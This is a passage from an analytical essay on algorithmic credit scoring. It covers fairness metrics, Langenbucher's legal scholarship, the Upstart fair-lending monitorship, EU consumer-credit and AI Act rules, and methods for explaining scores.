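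A fixed ratio can also mislead. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of 0.97 looks acceptable, yet the second group is refused two and a half times as often. In small samples, a low ratio may reflect only chance. Approval rates of 60% and 42% could be due to chance with 50 applicants in each group, but hardly with 1,000.

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin offer a more formal approach in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Management Science, 2026). Their method tests whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would explain, either among all applicants or among those who are similar in relevant respects, which someone still has to choose. It then identifies the variables responsible, so the lender can try changing those instead of rebuilding the whole model.

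The choice of fairness measure matters too, because some reasonable measures conflict. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, set out a short proof. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *x* the average predicted risk of its members who would repay, and *y* the average predicted risk of those who would default. If the predictions are right on average for the group, then

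(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *p* = *x* / (1 + *x* − *y*).

It also seems fair for good borrowers to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for bad borrowers. If predicted risk matches the actual default rate in each group, a lender can meet both conditions only when the groups default at the same rate or its predictions are perfect. Upstart's compliance plan gave priority to correct predictions. If disparities had increased, the next step was to check whether people with similar predicted risk defaulted at similar rates in each group.

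The law generally doesn't specify which measure should take priority. Zehlike and colleagues propose a method for adjusting scores towards a weighted compromise, but the decision-maker has to choose the weights.

### How much accuracy to give up

Inaccurate scores can harm both banks and borrowers. A bank that misjudges its borrowers loses money, and enough bad loans can threaten its survival. In the slides, Langenbucher lists supervisory concerns among the possible defences and leaves open how to balance discrimination and financial stability. Someone who receives a loan they can't repay ends up with debt, fees and a worse credit record, so a higher approval rate doesn't always benefit borrowers.

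A model can predict recorded defaults accurately and still misjudge people. If lenders used to charge a minority excessive interest, more of its members will have defaulted because their loans were harder to repay. A model trained on those records will rate the group as risky, and lenders who use it will charge the group more again. Langenbucher also describes a US hospital algorithm that used the cost of past care to measure how ill patients were. Less had been spent on Black patients, so they had to be sicker than white patients to receive the same score. Her footnotes indicate that she discussed this case in the 2020 article as well.

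Two studies of US mortgages help to separate the gaps between groups that accuracy might justify from those it can't. The first, *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022), compared traditional statistics with machine learning. According to Langenbucher, machine learning slightly improved access to credit but widened the differences in interest rates between groups. Many majority borrowers looked less risky under the new method, while about as many Black borrowers looked riskier as looked less risky. A lender could defend such differences as the result of better predictions, provided the underlying data are sound.

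Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, looked for differences in interest rates that risk could not explain. They used loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which protect lenders against default for a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Among borrowers who matched on both, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on loans to buy a home, or about $158 a year on $200,000. Online lenders charged them 0.053 points more. The researchers suspected that minority borrowers compared fewer offers and that lenders took advantage of this. A lender could not justify such a mark-up by arguing that it predicts risk accurately.

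The harder case is a fairer model that predicts slightly less well. Suppose the lender in the invented example could switch to a second model that approves 580 people in group A and 464 in group B. The ratio rises to exactly 0.80, and the default rate among approved borrowers also rises, from 4.0% to 4.3%.

The lender could still earn more with the second model, because it would make more loans. With the first model it makes 1,020, of which about 41 default, and with the second it makes 1,044, of which about 45 default. The second model therefore adds about 20 loans that borrowers repay and 4 that they don't. The lender earns less with it only if a default costs more than about five times what a repaid loan earns. That is quite possible, since the lender can lose most of the sum lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when a loan is repaid.

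If the law compares only people with similar incomes, the lender can keep the first model without further argument. If it compares everyone, the claimant will point to the second model as a less discriminatory alternative. Langenbucher wrote in 2023 that an alternative must be equally fit for purpose. A strict reading favours the lender, because the second model's default rate is 4.3% and the first's is 4.0%. The EU's proportionality test seems to leave more room for a court to decide that avoiding three defaults per thousand loans does not justify refusing 44 more people in group B. In the US, the claimant would first need a law that still recognises disparate impact, such as the Fair Housing Act if these were mortgages.

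The lender would also have to show that the difference in defaults is real. A gap of 0.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance with about 1,000 loans under each model, but probably not with 100,000.

Upstart faced much the same dispute. In 2020 it agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax independently monitor its lending. The monitor found that Black applicants were approved less often than white applicants and identified an alternative model that reduced the gap. Upstart objected that the alternative was less accurate. According to the monitor's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

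## How Langenbucher and other authors used and revised the framework

The 2020 article assessed credit scoring under data protection and anti-discrimination law. In her later work, Langenbucher argues that anti-discrimination law is poorly suited to AI lending and that financial regulation is the better remedy. The 2020 abstract does not show whether she already held this view, but her later footnotes give some clues.

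Langenbucher's 2022 working paper, revised in 2023, cites the article more than a dozen times. Most of these citations only give background on how US and EU law treat credit reports, why few consumers use their rights, whether firms must disclose their models, and how disparate impact compares with indirect discrimination. But one footnote cites the article as "advocating a sectoral approach" to supervision, in which an authority that knows the industry oversees its models.

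This preference helps explain her early criticism of the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft classed credit scoring as high-risk, but Langenbucher (2021), in *A European regulation of credit scoring?*, objected that it contained no common rules for scoring firms. The US had regulated such firms since the 1970s, while in Germany only general trade and data protection law applied to SCHUFA. The draft added another general law without bringing together the rules on data collection, correction, explanation and discrimination.

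She also criticised the way the draft divided supervision. If a bank and a scoring firm built the same model, the banking supervisor would check the bank's version, and a new AI authority, also responsible for medical devices and self-driving cars, would check the scoring firm's. Data protection authorities and anti-discrimination bodies would also have powers. Langenbucher expected the authorities' standards to differ, which would make it harder to enforce consumers' rights. Her concern is most serious when a bank buys its scores, because different authorities then oversee parts of the same decision.

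### Why anti-discrimination law fits AI lending badly

In the working paper, Langenbucher imagines three lenders that each claim to obey the law. One openly includes sex or race in its model and says this is just one useful predictor among many. That is disparate treatment, but a US claimant may struggle to prove that including sex or race changed the decision, because the model can often infer the same information from other variables.

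Another lender leaves out protected characteristics but deliberately chooses variables that correlate closely with them. Courts occasionally treat this as direct discrimination. British judges did so when a council offered a swimming-pool discount to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. But most courts require an almost perfect match between the variable and the characteristic. Without one, the outcome under US law depends on whether the lender chose the variable because of its effect on the protected group or in spite of it.

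Langenbucher worries most about lenders that don't choose the variables themselves. They give a black-box model a huge amount of data and follow its predictions, knowing that some combination of variables may stand in for race or sex. Because they only want to make a profit, they escape liability for disparate treatment. But making them liable for awareness alone would give them a reason not to test their models for unequal results.

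It is also unclear how closely a variable must be linked to a protected characteristic. In a 2023 summary of the paper, Langenbucher uses pregnancy as an example. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that excluding pregnancy from a disability plan was not sex discrimination, and Congress had to change the law. The EU Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion in 1990. This question used to arise for only a few variables. Machine learning may now find bundles of shopping and phone data that predict sex almost as well as pregnancy does, and courts have not settled how to treat them.

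The remaining claim is disparate impact. A claimant might be able to identify the responsible variable among the ten that the German furniture shop used, but could hardly do so among hundreds of overlapping variables.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 applicants work part-time, 80 of them women, and a model refuses all 100. Ninety-five of these part-time workers, and five full-time workers, shop online on weekday mornings. If the lender deletes working hours and retrains the model, the new model can refuse the weekday-morning shoppers instead. Ninety-five of the 100 applicants it refuses were also refused before, and at least 75 are women. A court that tested working hours this way would conclude that they made almost no difference. If it restored working hours and deleted shopping times, it would conclude the same about shopping times.

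Langenbucher points out that if a claimant kept deleting variables, the court would end up judging a model that nobody used. If the claimant instead called the whole algorithm the neutral practice, the court would have to ask what would have happened without it, which has no clear answer when lending is fully automated. Langenbucher also considers requiring lenders to justify any unequal result, but she has serious reservations because lenders would have to answer for inequality they did not create, and the law would treat a model more strictly than a loan officer who discriminated more.

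She explains well why many claimants would lose, but the outcome depends largely on how strictly courts insist on a single cause. A judge could test overlapping variables as a group, as the CFPB required of Upstart in 2020, or compare the lender's model with another complete model that predicts equally well.

Anti-discrimination law would still leave some people without a claim. In an undated post for SAFE, a finance research institute in Frankfurt, Langenbucher mentions people who rarely update their software or whose phone batteries often die. If a model lowers their credit scores, the law helps them only if they happen to overlap with a protected group.

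### The turn to financial regulation

A lender learns that it misjudged a borrower when the borrower defaults, but it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Langenbucher contrasts a wrongful refusal with a melanoma that a doctor's software overlooks, which may be discovered when the patient returns. Competition therefore punishes bad loans more reliably than wrongful refusals, and this is a good reason to have someone other than the lender check the model.

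Langenbucher wants checks on both the data and the model, but she acknowledges that these checks have limits. Suppose a model was trained on data from a time when married women needed their husbands' signatures to borrow. After the law changes, the lender can delete marital status, but other variables still reflect the old rule. The data also include few loans to women who signed alone, so the model has few examples from which to learn something better.

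Consumers could help by correcting their data. This is easy for a wrong address, but it is unclear what it means for alternative data. An applicant can hardly correct a record of her taste in music or how fast she filled in a form. She may also never look at the record, because firms announce data collection in standard notices that people click through. Langenbucher therefore sees an advantage in the American notices, which reach consumers when a lender uses the data.

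Explaining a score can also help applicants game it. Langenbucher cites a later version of the Indian phone study, in which having a dating app installed raised the risk of default by 17%. Anyone who learned this could delete the app.

Her last topic is personalised pricing. A model that identifies overlooked good borrowers can also identify people who will accept a high interest rate because they need money urgently or don't compare offers. A lender that targets students or refugees in this way may not break any anti-discrimination law. Langenbucher suggests telling borrowers that prices differ even between comparable people, which might encourage them to shop around. She calls her whole outline "rough and preliminary", and it leaves the hardest choices open, such as how accurate a model has to be.

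### What the EU enacted

The EU has since adopted rules on all these points in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024.

| Concern | EU rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of models and data | AI Act: risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight and tests of accuracy | Developers of scoring systems generally assess their own compliance |
| Unsuitable data | Directive, Article 18: relevant and accurate financial information; no specially protected data or social networks | Permitted data can still act as proxies |
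| Explanation | Directive, Article 18: an explanation, a chance to respond and a review | The duty falls on the lender, not the scoring firm |
| Personalised pricing | Directive, Article 13: notice that an offer is personalised by automated processing | No duty to say that comparable borrowers pay less |
| Discrimination | Directive, Article 6: a ban covering consumer credit | No definition of indirect discrimination |

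The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act keeps the division that Langenbucher criticised in 2021, in which financial supervisors generally oversee banks while other authorities oversee scoring firms outside financial regulation.

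The Consumer Credit Directive began to apply on 20 November 2026. Germany's new credit law took effect that day and covers small loans and "buy now, pay later" purchases, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. Austria's law took effect the same day, according to Arbeiterkammer's *AK* (2026). Austrian lenders must now check creditworthiness even for interest-free instalments and refuse credit if they doubt that the customer can repay. As a result, more everyday purchases will probably depend on a credit score.

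Under the GDPR, a bank can try to avoid explaining a score by having its staff consider other factors. Article 18 makes this harder because, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the directive's right to an explanation applies as soon as the assessment involves automated processing. Górski argues that this right displaces a similar one in Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. That seems correct for loans, but Article 86 could still matter for an ordinary phone or electricity contract.

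The limits on data may have a larger effect. Lenders must use information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Bank-account data clearly qualify, but typing errors in an email address hardly do. A strict reading would rule out much of the alternative data that prompted the 2020 article, including some that might help applicants with little credit history. In a comment for SAFE on the draft, Langenbucher doubted that banning health data would achieve much, because a model could infer an illness from searches for a medicine. The final wording partly addresses her concern, since search histories are not financial information either.

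Article 6 forbids discrimination on grounds such as nationality, sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age, but allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Langenbucher noticed that the draft, unlike earlier directives, did not define indirect discrimination. She thought the ban covered it anyway, because lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to depart from established practice. The exception for objective criteria fits her reading, since lenders defend neutral rules against claims of indirect discrimination in much the same way.

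She also took some comfort from the draft's requirement that member states cap interest rates. The final directive gives member states more choice over how to prevent excessive rates, and the Arbeiterkammer complains that Austria did not introduce the cap it had demanded.

In February 2024 the German federal government also proposed replacing the scoring rules in paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act with a new paragraph 37a. The bill would have banned scores that used addresses, social network data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or specially protected data such as health records. It lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended in early 2025, leaving paragraph 31 in place at that point.

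### Explaining a score or justifying a decision

Even a lender that wants to explain a complex model has to rely on approximations. In *Explaining Explainability* (2025), Langenbucher and her co-authors Bauer, Gill and Lucia Franke examine two common methods and propose a new institution to apply them.

One method, SHAP, starts with the model's average score and divides the difference from the applicant's score among her characteristics. In the paper's example the average is 650 and an applicant called Alice scores 720. Her income adds 30 points, her low debts 20, her lack of late payments 25 and her long credit history 10. A new account costs her 10 points and heavy use of her credit limit 5, so that

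650 + 30 + 20 + 25 + 10 − 10 − 5 = 720.

The individual contributions depend on the people with whom the lender compares Alice. If it compared her only with other women, her sex would appear to contribute nothing, however much weight the model gave it. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could hide discrimination by choosing the comparison data. Alice also can't rely on the contributions to work out how to raise her score, because a positive contribution from her income does not mean that earning more would raise it.

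The other method produces "what if" explanations, such as how a higher income or less use of a credit limit would change the result. A lender can choose the explanation that suits it, a weakness that Langenbucher and Bauer criticised after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

Courts may not be well placed to prevent this. The regional court in Bayreuth ordered a scoring firm to disclose what the score would have been without each item of data. If several items carry the same information, removing them one at a time may make each seem unimportant. Claimants in discrimination cases face the same difficulty. Bauer and colleagues add that courts and data protection authorities often lack the expertise to judge such explanations.

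They therefore propose a neutral intermediary between consumers and scoring firms. It would hold the model, training data and documentation in a secure system and keep the firm's source code secret. An applicant could ask it for a plain-language report saying, for example, that low income and past missed payments led to the refusal and that another $1,000 in savings would probably have changed the result. Regulators would receive a report on the whole model, including its accuracy for different demographic groups. Human experts would check difficult cases. Each report would have to state that it only approximates how the model works.

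The intermediary could be a public agency or a business, but Bauer and colleagues see a legal problem with using a business. A business acting as the scoring firm's data processor would have to follow the firm's instructions, so it could not be independent. If it instead shared responsibility as a joint controller, it would take on much heavier duties under the GDPR. A public agency with its own legal powers seems the better choice, although Bauer and colleagues concede that it might be slow and lack expertise. Either body would still have to choose a method and comparison data, but a public agency would have no commercial interest in the result.

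Górski doubts that better technical explanations would help consumers much, because developers designed the explanation methods for their own use. A judge has to explain a ruling by giving reasons rather than describing which neurons fired, even when relying on an expert. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the argument that connects them to the refusal of credit.

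The difference matters if a lender refuses an applicant partly because of a dating app. A technical explanation would give the number of points she lost because of the app, while a justification would have to show why the app was a relevant and lawful reason, which would be difficult under Article 18. But a lender can write a persuasive justification afterwards that has little to do with how the model reached its result. Górski suggests that language models could help draft justifications but warns that they may invent facts. The applicant would therefore need both the lender's justification and independent evidence of what the model did. The intermediary could supply that evidence.

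Górski does not cite Langenbucher, and Bauer and colleagues, who include Langenbucher, do not list the 2020 article among their references. Apart from her own footnotes, there appears to be little engagement with the article.
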